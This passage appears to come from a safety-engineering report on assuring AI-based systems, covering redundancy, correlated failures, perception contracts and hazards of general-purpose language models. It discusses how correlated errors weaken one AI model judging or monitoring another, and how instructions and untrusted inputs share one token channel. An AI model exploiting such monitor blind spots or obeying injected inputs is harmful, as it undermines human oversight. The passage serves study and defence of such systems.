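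The remedy is hazard analysis of the whole system, including the guard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) did this for a hypothetical flight test in which a network flies one aircraft into formation with another, behind a guard that provides a geofence and collision avoidance. Its test plan includes flights with the network and flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network to test the guard. A good network rarely approaches the geofence, so flying it for many hours would reveal little about whether the guard works.

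## Redundancy from dissimilar components

A guard that relies on the network's perception repeats the network's errors, and a second perception system helps only if it makes different errors. Engineers had the same problem with ordinary programs decades ago.

### Why copies of software fail together

Engineers duplicate hardware because parts wear out, and identical parts rarely fail at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a report on an experiment led by NASA, points out that this reasoning does not automatically apply to software. A program fails when an input reaches a fault that has been there since release, so an identical copy given the same input fails too. Running two copies of a frozen, deterministic network therefore protects against a broken processor, but when the network gets an input wrong, both copies give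 the same wrong answer.

When several redundant parts fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Hardware has these too. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

The usual remedy is dissimilar redundancy, in which two or more channels do the same job in different ways. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Two programs are enough if the system has a safe state to fall back on. The Airbus A310 could land without its slat and flap controls, so these compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected if the outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish railways used two signalling programs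 around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs' outputs differed.

### What independence would give

Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 100 million demands (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸). This would get around the limits of testing, since about 30,000 failure-free demands can support the figure for each channel, while testing the pair directly would take about 300 million.

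Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures are shared. With p for the failure rate of one channel, the joint rate is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 5%, the joint failure rate is about five in a million, 500 times the rate under independence. The first term dominates, so the pair is only about 1/β, or 20, times better than a single channel. For the joint rate to be within a factor of two of the independent figure, β would have to be no more than 0.01%.

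Measuring β, the fraction of one channel's failures that the other shares, takes as much testing as measuring the pair's failure rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that β is at most 1%, engineers must observe about 300 failures of one channel, none of them shared by the other. If that channel fails once in 10,000 demands, this takes three million demands. Showing that β is at most 0.01% takes 300 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very high reliability.

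Independence is also doubtful because some inputs are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985. This can make channels fail together even if the teams that built them never communicated. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and every channel has a 1% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on an easy one. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 demands, as before. But both fail on a given hard demand with probability one in 10,000, so they fail together once in a million demands, 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

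By the same reasoning, a designer should look for two channels where the demands that are hard for one are easy for the other, because the joint failure rate can then fall below the product of their individual rates.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

To test whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and could not discuss the task. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with a reference program's.

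Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if the failures had been independent. Such shared failures occurred 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases because computers round. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Having teams at different universities did not prevent shared faults, which turned up at both.

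#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They said that the programmers were students with no prescribed development process, that the testing was inadequate, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

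In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than any the critics had published. The critics' experiment had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, and different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The failures of one participant with more than ten years of professional experience correlated with those of a student who had none. The researchers in the NASA-led experiment, who included one of the critics, tested 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

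The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The critics were right that one small program cannot establish how many failures a pair of avionics programs would share, but Knight and Leveson had not claimed that it could. They also noticed that better process makes the programs more alike. Programs that vote on intermediate results must all calculate those results, so the specification has to prescribe much of the method.

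Voting still helped. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have failed about once.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of AI coding tool, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. This fault appeared in all three programming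 languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

Majority voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and voting easily removes a fault that only one program has. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because two of the three programs were wrong on the same inputs.

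Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar results on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where designers most want redundancy.

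### Networks that make the same mistakes

Developers can train two networks from different starting weights, with different architectures or on different data. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that ensembles of perception networks are more reliable than their individual members, but add that the benefit is hard to estimate in any particular case. Language models are easier to study in large numbers because researchers can put the same questions to hundreds of them.

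Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

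#### One model checking another

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

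n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so these three are worth about 1.4.

Correlated errors make one judge much less able to catch another's mistakes. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is also wrong on about 60% of the pairs the first gets wrong, so it catches only about 40% of the first judge's errors. An independent judge with the same accuracy would catch 92%.

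Weaker models share fewer of these errors. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and smaller open-weight ones, which were wrong on about 34% of pairs. At those rates, a small model would flag more than half of a leading model's errors, but also about a third of its correct answers.

Some of the correlation may come from flaws in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible causes of shared errors. A few wrong labels have little effect on the measured error rate of a model that fails a third of the time, but they could account for much of an 8% error rate, so the 60% figure may be too high.

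Judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a large Qwen model to grade a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model. The judge marked more of the smaller Qwen's answers correct (71%, against 67% for Llama), although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen).

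#### Adding more models

Pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the channels in a group fail together. If three channels each fail on half of all inputs, independently of one another, all three fail together on one input in eight. Suppose instead that the first two are independent and the third fails exactly when only one of them does. Every pair is still independent, but all three never fail together. If the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both succeed, every pair is again independent, but all three fail together on one input in four.

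Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times what a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote or choice among their answers could have got those 17 right. Voting can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

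*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while most of the other models correlated at about 0.90. Shared errors are therefore not inevitable, but a designer would have to measure the correlation for the particular models and task, and again after each update.

### How fusion failed in the 2018 Uber crash

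Different types of sensors should have trouble with different scenes. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, radar uses radio waves, and a camera needs enough light to form an image. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had all three. Radar and lidar both detected her in time, so the failure was in the software that combined the detections into one model of the scene.

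Bloomfield and Rushby describe a priority scheme that preferred first one sensor and then another. But after radar's first label, every change of label in the accident timeline came from lidar, so disagreement between sensors was only part of the problem. The system also made assumptions about movement based on each label. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel in the same direction as the Uber, in the neighbouring lane. It could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter's summary of the investigation, adds that the system restarted tracking with each new label.

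At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about six metres between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact. A tracker that ignored the labels could have calculated that movement from the positions alone. The system recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. According to the investigators' report, as quoted by WLRN (2019), "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The three types of sensor relied on different physics, but they all fed one design that lacked this requirement. The Volvo's own driver-assistance functions did not operate while Uber's computer was driving.

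Even correct fusion trades misses against false alarms. Suppose two independent sensors each miss 1% of pedestrians and each raise a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian misses only 0.01% of pedestrians but brakes unnecessarily in about 2% of empty scenes. A car that brakes only when both sensors agree brakes unnecessarily in only 0.01% of empty scenes but misses about 2% of pedestrians. If the fusion software loses one pedestrian in 1,000, no improvement to the sensors can bring the miss rate below 0.1%.

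### Where channels differ most

Two channels can share failures through anything they have in common, so designers can start by listing it:

| Pair of channels | What they have in common | Likely shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one network | Everything but the hardware | Every error of the learned function |
| Two networks with different architectures, trained on the same data | Images and labels | Scenes missing from the data, wrong labels |
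| Two networks trained on different data, using the same camera | The image | Glare, darkness, dirt on the lens |
| A camera network and a lidar network | Often the same recorded drives, and the fusion software | Situations missing from the drives, faults in fusion |
| Learned perception and conventional radar braking | The vehicle and its safety requirements | Hazards that nobody specified |

Training labels are an easily overlooked source of common failures. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers need so much training data that they often have another AI system label it. If that system misses people in wheelchairs, every network trained on its labels may learn to miss them too, whatever its architecture.

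The last pair in the table differs most, because conventional braking uses no training data and measures distance by different physics, but it responds to only some hazards. Between the extremes, designers can give the second channel a simpler task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a channel that detects objects without classifying them and surrounds each with a cautious margin. Uber's changing labels could not have affected such a channel, but they warn that credible evidence that a simpler model is more trustworthy is hard to provide.

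Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware. Hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make parts fail differently.

### Fewer demands on the final safeguard

Engineers cannot multiply failure rates unless they can show that β is tiny. Without that evidence, they can still claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby do in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), that a dissimilar learned layer reduces how often a conventional emergency system must act, just as an action guard reduces demands on its backup.

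Engineers can check that claim by counting. Suppose a fleet drives a million hours a month and the emergency system brakes hard once every 1,000 hours, or 1,000 times a month. If a dissimilar layer prevents 900 of those events, the improvement is obvious within weeks. A joint failure that happens once in 100 million hours would occur in the same fleet only about once every eight years.

Reducing the number of demands on the emergency system may not reduce accidents, because the demands that remain may be the hard ones. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 monthly demands are hard, and that the emergency system fails on 1% of those and never on the others. It then fails 0.2 times a month. If the new layer removes 900 easy demands and no hard ones, the emergency system still fails 0.2 times a month. Multiplying the old failure rate per demand by the new number of demands would give 0.02, a tenth of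 the actual rate. Passengers have 900 fewer emergency stops, but the safety argument should still use 0.2 failures a month unless there is evidence that the new layer also handles hard demands.

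## Perception contracts and assume-guarantee reasoning

The designers of a drone's geofence guard need to know how far off the drone's measured position may be, but not how its navigation system works. They rely on a guarantee, such as an error of at most 5 metres, that holds only under stated assumptions, such as enough satellites in view. Engineers call this way of combining parts assume-guarantee reasoning.

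As Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) define it in *Pacti*, a contract is a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. A component satisfies the contract if G holds in every environment that meets A. To prove a property P of a system made of two parts, M₁ and M₂, engineers then need two results:

- M₁ has property P wherever A holds.
- M₂ always makes A true.

Neither proof depends on the internals of the other part. Engineers can also derive the contract for a part they have not yet chosen. If the drone needs 50 metres to stop and the guard acts 60 metres from the fence, they know before choosing a supplier that the navigation system can have an error of up to 10 metres. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, proved a safety property for a pair of automated vehicles from contracts written as linear inequalities. When M₂ is a camera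 and a neural network, the second result is the harder one to prove.

### What a perception contract states

To prove that a network always sees correctly, engineers would first have to specify which images show, say, a car half a metre left of the lane's centre. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues consider this impossible because nobody can formally describe all the images that a camera might capture from a given position. It is far easier to specify that the vehicle must stay in its lane. A perception contract uses that requirement to determine how large the network's errors may be. In an analogy from Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, a driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by staying 5 mph below the limit.

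Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a formal definition in *Refining Perception Contracts*. Let x be the true state of the vehicle, c the conditions, such as light and weather, and o(x, c) the network's estimate. R is the set of safe states. A perception contract M gives each x a set M(x) of allowed estimates, with two properties:

1. Conformance: o(x, c) is in M(x) for every state x and all conditions c in the stated ranges.
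2. Correctness: if the controller receives any estimate in M(x) at each step, even the least helpful one, the vehicle never leaves R.

If both hold, and the stated range of x covers every state the vehicle can reach, the real vehicle never leaves R. Either property is easy to achieve alone. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, all networks conform, but the vehicle will crash. If M(x) contains only the true value, the controller's task is easy, but no real network conforms.

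### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a vehicle may be at most 1 metre to either side of the lane's centre. Its true offset is y, positive to the right, and the network's estimate is y + d, where the error d is at most e in either direction. At each step, the controller moves the vehicle back by half the estimated offset, so the new offset is

y − (y + d)/2 = (y − d)/2

If y is within 1 metre and d is within e, the new offset is at most (1 + e)/2, which is no more than 1 metre as long as e is at most 1 metre. The contract therefore still applies at the next step, and by induction the offset stays within 1 metre at every later step. The induction also removes an apparent circularity, in which the network conforms only where the vehicle is supposed to be and the vehicle stays there only if the network conforms. If e is 1.2 metres, however, a vehicle at 1 metre with an error of −1.2 metres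 moves to 1.1 metres and leaves the lane.

A single error limit for every position is stricter than necessary. The new offset stays within 1 metre for any estimate between 2y − 2 and 2y + 2. At the centre, the network can therefore be wrong by 2 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, it can overestimate the offset by 3 metres but underestimate it by only 1. Astorga and colleagues point out the same pattern in real lane keeping, where a vehicle in mid-lane tolerates more error than one at the edge.

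A network that always outputs zero also passes this looser contract. The vehicle then never corrects its course, but nothing in the model pushes it off course. If wind can move the vehicle by up to 0.1 metres at each step, the uniform limit on e falls to 0.8 metres. At the right-hand edge the estimate must then be at least 0.2, so the constant network fails. The contract's value therefore depends on how well the model engineers used to derive it matches the real vehicle.

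### Building a contract from data

Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built contracts of this kind for a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. The car had to stay within 2 metres of the lane's centre. They took offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees, and divided these states into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell, they did the following:

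1. They generated at least 300 images, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and ran the perception software on them.
2. They fitted a linear relation between the true values and the estimates, to capture any consistent bias in that cell.
3. They calculated how far an estimate could lie from the fitted value before the controller might increase the car's tracking error, a measure that combines its offset and heading. This distance became the radius of the allowed set.
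4. They measured the share of estimates in a test set that fell inside the allowed set.

The third step depends on the controller and the vehicle model, and a program-checking tool confirmed the result on the controller's code. Only the fourth step tests whether the network satisfies the contract. With the finest division, the share exceeded 90% in several cells. Smaller cells helped because a linear relation fits a small region better, and because one awkward state no longer shrinks the allowed set for a large region. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised the share but covered fewer roads.

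The contract failed near the centre of the lane. Hsieh and colleagues required the tracking error never to grow, which is stricter than requiring the car to stay in its lane. Under this rule, the one-dimensional vehicle could tolerate an underestimate of only 1 centimetre when it was 1 centimetre right of centre, and no camera network is that accurate. They consider the failure less important there because the car is safest near the centre, but it shows how much the result depends on the requirement chosen for the proof.

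Astorga and colleagues use a learning algorithm to propose a contract, which is a logical formula that admits every pair of true value and estimate in the data. A verification engine then searches for an estimate that the formula allows but that would break the vehicle's safety, and the algorithm uses each such counterexample to propose a better formula. The final contract is proved correct and covers every image in the data set, but there is no proof that it covers new images.

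Hsieh and colleagues caution that a share of 90% doesn't mean the car has a 90% probability of being safe, because they sampled positions and lighting evenly and real cars don't encounter them evenly. A later version by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, describes a formal link between the real network and its approximation as "well beyond available verification techniques".

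### Narrowing the conditions until the proof succeeds

When a network performs badly in some conditions, there may be no contract that satisfies both properties, and engineers can exclude those conditions. Li and colleagues automated this exclusion for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres. A network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a conventional algorithm calculates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the approach.

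The procedure starts with a wide range of ambient light and sun angles and fits a contract to sampled images. It then calculates every path the aircraft could take if the estimates obeyed the contract. If some of these paths leave the boxes, it splits the set of starting positions, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, fits a new contract and tries again. If all the paths are outside the boxes at some moment, it reports a counterexample.

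For one set of starting positions, the proof succeeded after 12 rounds. By then the procedure had removed most dim and very bright light, as expected. It had also removed a range of nearly normal light in which glare from the sun hid the runway's key points, although the same sun angle was acceptable in dimmer light. Someone writing an operational design domain by hand, with separate limits for brightness and sun angle, could easily have missed that combination.

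The contract had a target conformance of 90%. To show this with 99.9% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, Li and colleagues needed about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000, and 92.4% of the estimates fell inside the contract. They then simulated landings. All 30 in the remaining conditions met the requirement, and eight of ten in the removed conditions failed. In a second study, of a drone flying through gates, all 20 flights in the conditions that the procedure had kept were safe, and 19 of 20 flights outside them failed.

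The simulations show that the procedure removed the right conditions, but they don't establish that landing is safe in the remaining conditions. The theorem requires every estimate to obey the contract, and about 410 of the 30,000 estimates in the 30 successful landings did not, an average of 14 per landing. Unless these violations were concentrated in a few landings, the theorem applied to hardly any of the landings, and the aircraft landed safely because it could tolerate more error than the contract allowed. The remaining evidence is 30 landings without a failure, which supports a failure probability below about 10% at 95% confidence. By comparison, the target for missed signs in Pai's taxiing example, where failure is only Minor, was 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

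To rely on the theorem, engineers would need much higher conformance. If a landing uses 1,000 estimates and at most one landing in 1,000 may contain a breach, a breach rate of one in a million estimates would be enough. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about three million independent images, all representative of real landings, with no breaches. Engineers could instead widen M(x) to make breaches rarer, but the controller would then have to cope with larger errors.

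Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) later extended the method in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* to prove that an aircraft stays within bounds and also converges on its intended path. They tested it with both rendered and Google Earth images.

### Using a contract in reverse

A perception contract gives the allowed estimates for each true state, but a vehicle in operation has only the estimate. An inverse contract gives the true states that could have produced a given estimate. If the one-dimensional vehicle's estimated offset is 0.4 metres and the error is at most 0.3 metres, the true offset is between 0.1 and 0.7 metres.

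*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes using such a contract to land a real quadcopter on a pad. Conventional software located a marker on the pad, and its errors came mainly from poor synchronisation between the camera and the system tracking the drone. A small neural network, trained on 5,000 measurements, calculated an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. If the ellipsoid was too big to fit in the landing zone, the drone moved and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that took every estimate as correct failed in nine.

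The learned contract fitted its training conditions closely, with the true position outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. When Sun and colleagues raised the camera buffer setting from its training value of 1 to 5, the images lagged further behind and the figure rose to 11.05%. The drone, pad and room were the same, so the added delay was enough to invalidate the contract.

#### Correcting a car's perception

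Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied the inverse contract to cruise control. At each moment, their software works out which states could have produced the estimate, picks the riskiest (the one closest to a collision or to the edge of the lane), and steers and brakes as if the car were in that state. They prove that the car stays safe if the set of possible states always contains the true one and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

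Miao and colleagues simulated 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With two perception networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, the car was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios and failed in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe and lengthened journeys by 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to moments when the true state was outside the set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

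Recovery also varied with the controller. All three used the same networks and contract, but the correction recovered all 15 scenarios with one steering method, 12 with another and 6 with the third. At 91.2% conformance, the guarantee no longer held for any of them, and the outcome depended on how well each controller tolerated errors.

### Deriving the contract without the network

Engineers can also work out what the controller needs from a network before they examine one. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed contracts for networks in autonomous systems, but did not settle how to connect them precisely to the safety of the whole system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) made that connection by calculating the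 weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that still keeps the system safe.

Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from a taxiway's centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees from it. In the simplest model, distance and heading each have three ranges, so the network can give nine answers, and the controller responds with "straight", "left" or "right". Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked that the aircraft was safe with perfect perception. They then assumed the network could give any answer and traced each unsafe outcome back to the answers that led to it.

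When the aircraft is far to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine answers are acceptable: the correct one, "far right and pointing straight", and "near the centre and pointing right". All three make the controller turn left, which is all that matters there. Engineers can test a network against this rule using labelled images. The rule doesn't depend on the network, so it remains valid after retraining.

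#### The assumption as a monitor

The rules for labelled images refer to the true position, which isn't available on the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a second, stricter assumption that refers only to the network's answers, for use as a monitor during taxiing. The monitor can guarantee safety without the true position because the aircraft starts from a known position and each answer triggers a known command. For example, if the aircraft starts near the centre line, pointing straight, and turns right, the monitor next accepts only answers that trigger a left turn. In effect, it calculates the aircraft's position from the commands, so the guarantee holds only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts. A crosswind or a slippery taxiway could make the calculated position wrong and invalidate the guarantee.

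The assumption behind the monitor has far fewer states than the model of the controller and aircraft. With nine possible answers, the model had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 303 possible answers, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. A laptop computed the larger assumption in about 82 seconds.

But the monitor eventually interrupts the aircraft. Using error rates from 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though much more slowly for a more accurate network.

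### Contracts that hold with a certain probability

Contracts that bound an error in metres suit a lane, a runway or a landing pad, whose presence the system can assume. But if a network misses a pedestrian, it produces no distance estimate to compare with the true distance. A probabilistic contract can cover missed objects by specifying how often each kind of error occurs.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts with a confusion matrix for TaxiNet, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues convert the counts into probabilities and combine them with a model of the controller and aircraft, so that software can calculate the chance of an unsafe state over a whole journey. When the aircraft is near the centre line, the network places it there 96.2% of the time, but when the aircraft is far to the left,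 the network still answers "near the centre" 68.1% of the time.

This calculation treats each image as an independent draw from the matrix, which makes the chance of five such wrong answers in a row 0.681⁵, or about 15%. As with missed taxiway signs, a lasting cause such as a shadow or a worn line would correlate the errors and could raise that chance to as much as 68%.

Lighting also changes the matrix. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports separate counts for bright and dark images. For one aircraft position, counting only four of the possible answers, TaxiNet was right on 475 of 562 bright images (85%) and 125 of 1,094 dark ones (11%), so a single average would be inaccurate for both. Instead of averaging, the paper's method searches for a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that holds from step to step in each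 scenario and keeps the chance of failure at the next step below a chosen limit. With a limit of one in a million, a journey of 1,000 steps has at most a 0.1% chance of failure.

Error rates estimated from test counts are uncertain. If a detector misses a car in 20 of 1,000 images, its true miss rate could plausibly be 3% instead of 2%. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the model a range for each probability so that the analysis can assume the worst value. They applied this to automatic braking with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in a driving simulator.

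*Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (2023) points out that if one component satisfies its contract only with some probability, that uncertainty must carry through to the requirement on the whole system. For example, if perception violates its contract on at most 0.1% of journeys and the brakes violate theirs on at most 0.01%, the system fails on at most 0.11%, whether or not the violations are related.

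The probability that a contract holds can also overstate the component's reliability. Under the definition in *ScenicProver* (2025), a simulated run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption doesn't. If the assumption is clear weather, which occurs in 10% of runs, and the guarantee fails in half of those, the contract holds with 95% probability. Engineers should therefore also report how often the guarantee holds when the assumption does.

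### What monitoring can add

The proof that a vehicle stays safe under a contract is only as sound as the model of the vehicle. The claim that the network obeys the contract is statistical and covers only conditions like those sampled. The landing study varied light and sun angle, so its conformance figure does not cover a dirty lens or a runway with different markings. Zheng and colleagues add that contracts fail if the same number means different things in different components. If perception measures the distance to the car ahead from the windscreen and the controller treats it as measured from the bumper, both can meet their contracts while the gap is a metre or more shorter than the controller assumes.

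Monitoring can find contract breaches before they do harm. Astorga and colleagues recommend driving where special sensors supply the true position and checking each estimate against the contract. This catches faults that checking only for lane departures would miss. For the one-dimensional vehicle, the contract limits the error to 1 metre. If the network errs by 1.5 metres while the vehicle is at the centre, the vehicle moves only 0.75 metres and stays in the lane, but the estimate has breached the contract. The same error in the wrong direction at the edge would take the vehicle to 1.25 metres from the centre, outside the lane.

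A vehicle can detect some contract breaches without special sensors by comparing successive estimates. Suppose the error bound e is 0.2 metres and the vehicle's estimated position is 0.6 metres. If the controller then changes the position by −0.3 metres, the next estimate should be between −0.1 and 0.7 metres. If it is 0.9 metres, at least one of the two estimates breached the contract.

This check can't detect a constant error. If the network mistakes a seam in the road for a lane marking and always reports the vehicle 1.5 metres too far to the right, each estimate is still exactly half the one before, as it should be. The controller steers until the estimate is zero, which leaves the vehicle 1.5 metres too far to the left. To detect the error, the vehicle needs another source of position, such as satellite navigation with a detailed map, that is accurate to well under a metre and doesn't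 share the network's error. If such a source were always available, the controller could steer by it and would no longer need the network to find the lane.

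## Why general-purpose models escape narrow functions and bounded domains

A perception contract can limit a lane-keeping network's error in metres because the network does one job and outputs one kind of number. A general-purpose model, like a large language model, can draft a letter, summarise a medical record or look for flaws in a program, and its developer did not list these tasks before training it. Companies often build single-purpose products around such models, so engineers need to know whether narrowing the product can restore the premises that don't hold for the model itself.

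### Hazard analysis without a fixed function

Engineers analysing an aircraft's altitude hold function ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. That question has no general answer for a language model, because the same wrong number might spoil a recipe in one product and cause an overdose in another. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think it is difficult to carry out, for the model alone, the first five steps of conventional safety engineering, which run from describing the environment to checking that the requirements cover every hazard. They leave these steps to the companies that build applications on the model.

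Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis feasible for a specific application, though it may need new methods. They suggest asking what an incompetent or malicious person might do in the same role. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter, and in less than a day hostile users had trained it to post racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby say Microsoft should have anticipated this.

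A narrow application can also remove hazards. A medical advice service doesn't need its language model to explain how to make chemical weapons, and if it cannot send the model such a request, engineers can leave that hazard out of the analysis. A service that fills in a fixed form with a patient's age and blood pressure can make only medical requests, while one that forwards whatever the patient types can send any request. Reviewers can show that nothing in an autopilot calls the unused functions of a mathematical library, but any sentence a patient types might trigger an ability that the product doesn't need.

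### Harm from a model that works

In a fault tree, harm begins with a failure, so a component that fails less often makes the system safer. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a general-purpose model can also cause harm through its capabilities. It might do what a user asks and help them make a biological weapon, run a campaign to influence an election or find a vulnerability in a computer system.

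Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, one in a million is for help with a serious crime, and the model refuses 99% of those. One such request gets through each day. If the model's help is useful 10% of the time, it assists a serious crime about once every ten days. A more capable model that refuses just as often but gives useful help half the time does so every two days, so engineers can't control this risk by making the model more accurate.

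Correct behaviour may also depend on the user's purpose. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Some designers would want the model to withhold a dangerous answer, but few would want it to give a pharmacist a wrong one after a mention of overdose. A specification would have to say when a wrong answer is acceptable, but a user with a harmful purpose can avoid mentioning it.

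### One channel for every input

A flight computer receives speed in one variable and altitude in another. Each has a valid range, and neither can be read as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, attached files, images and the results of tools such as web searches as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part came from, but the model learns to use them through training, and its arithmetic does not enforce them.

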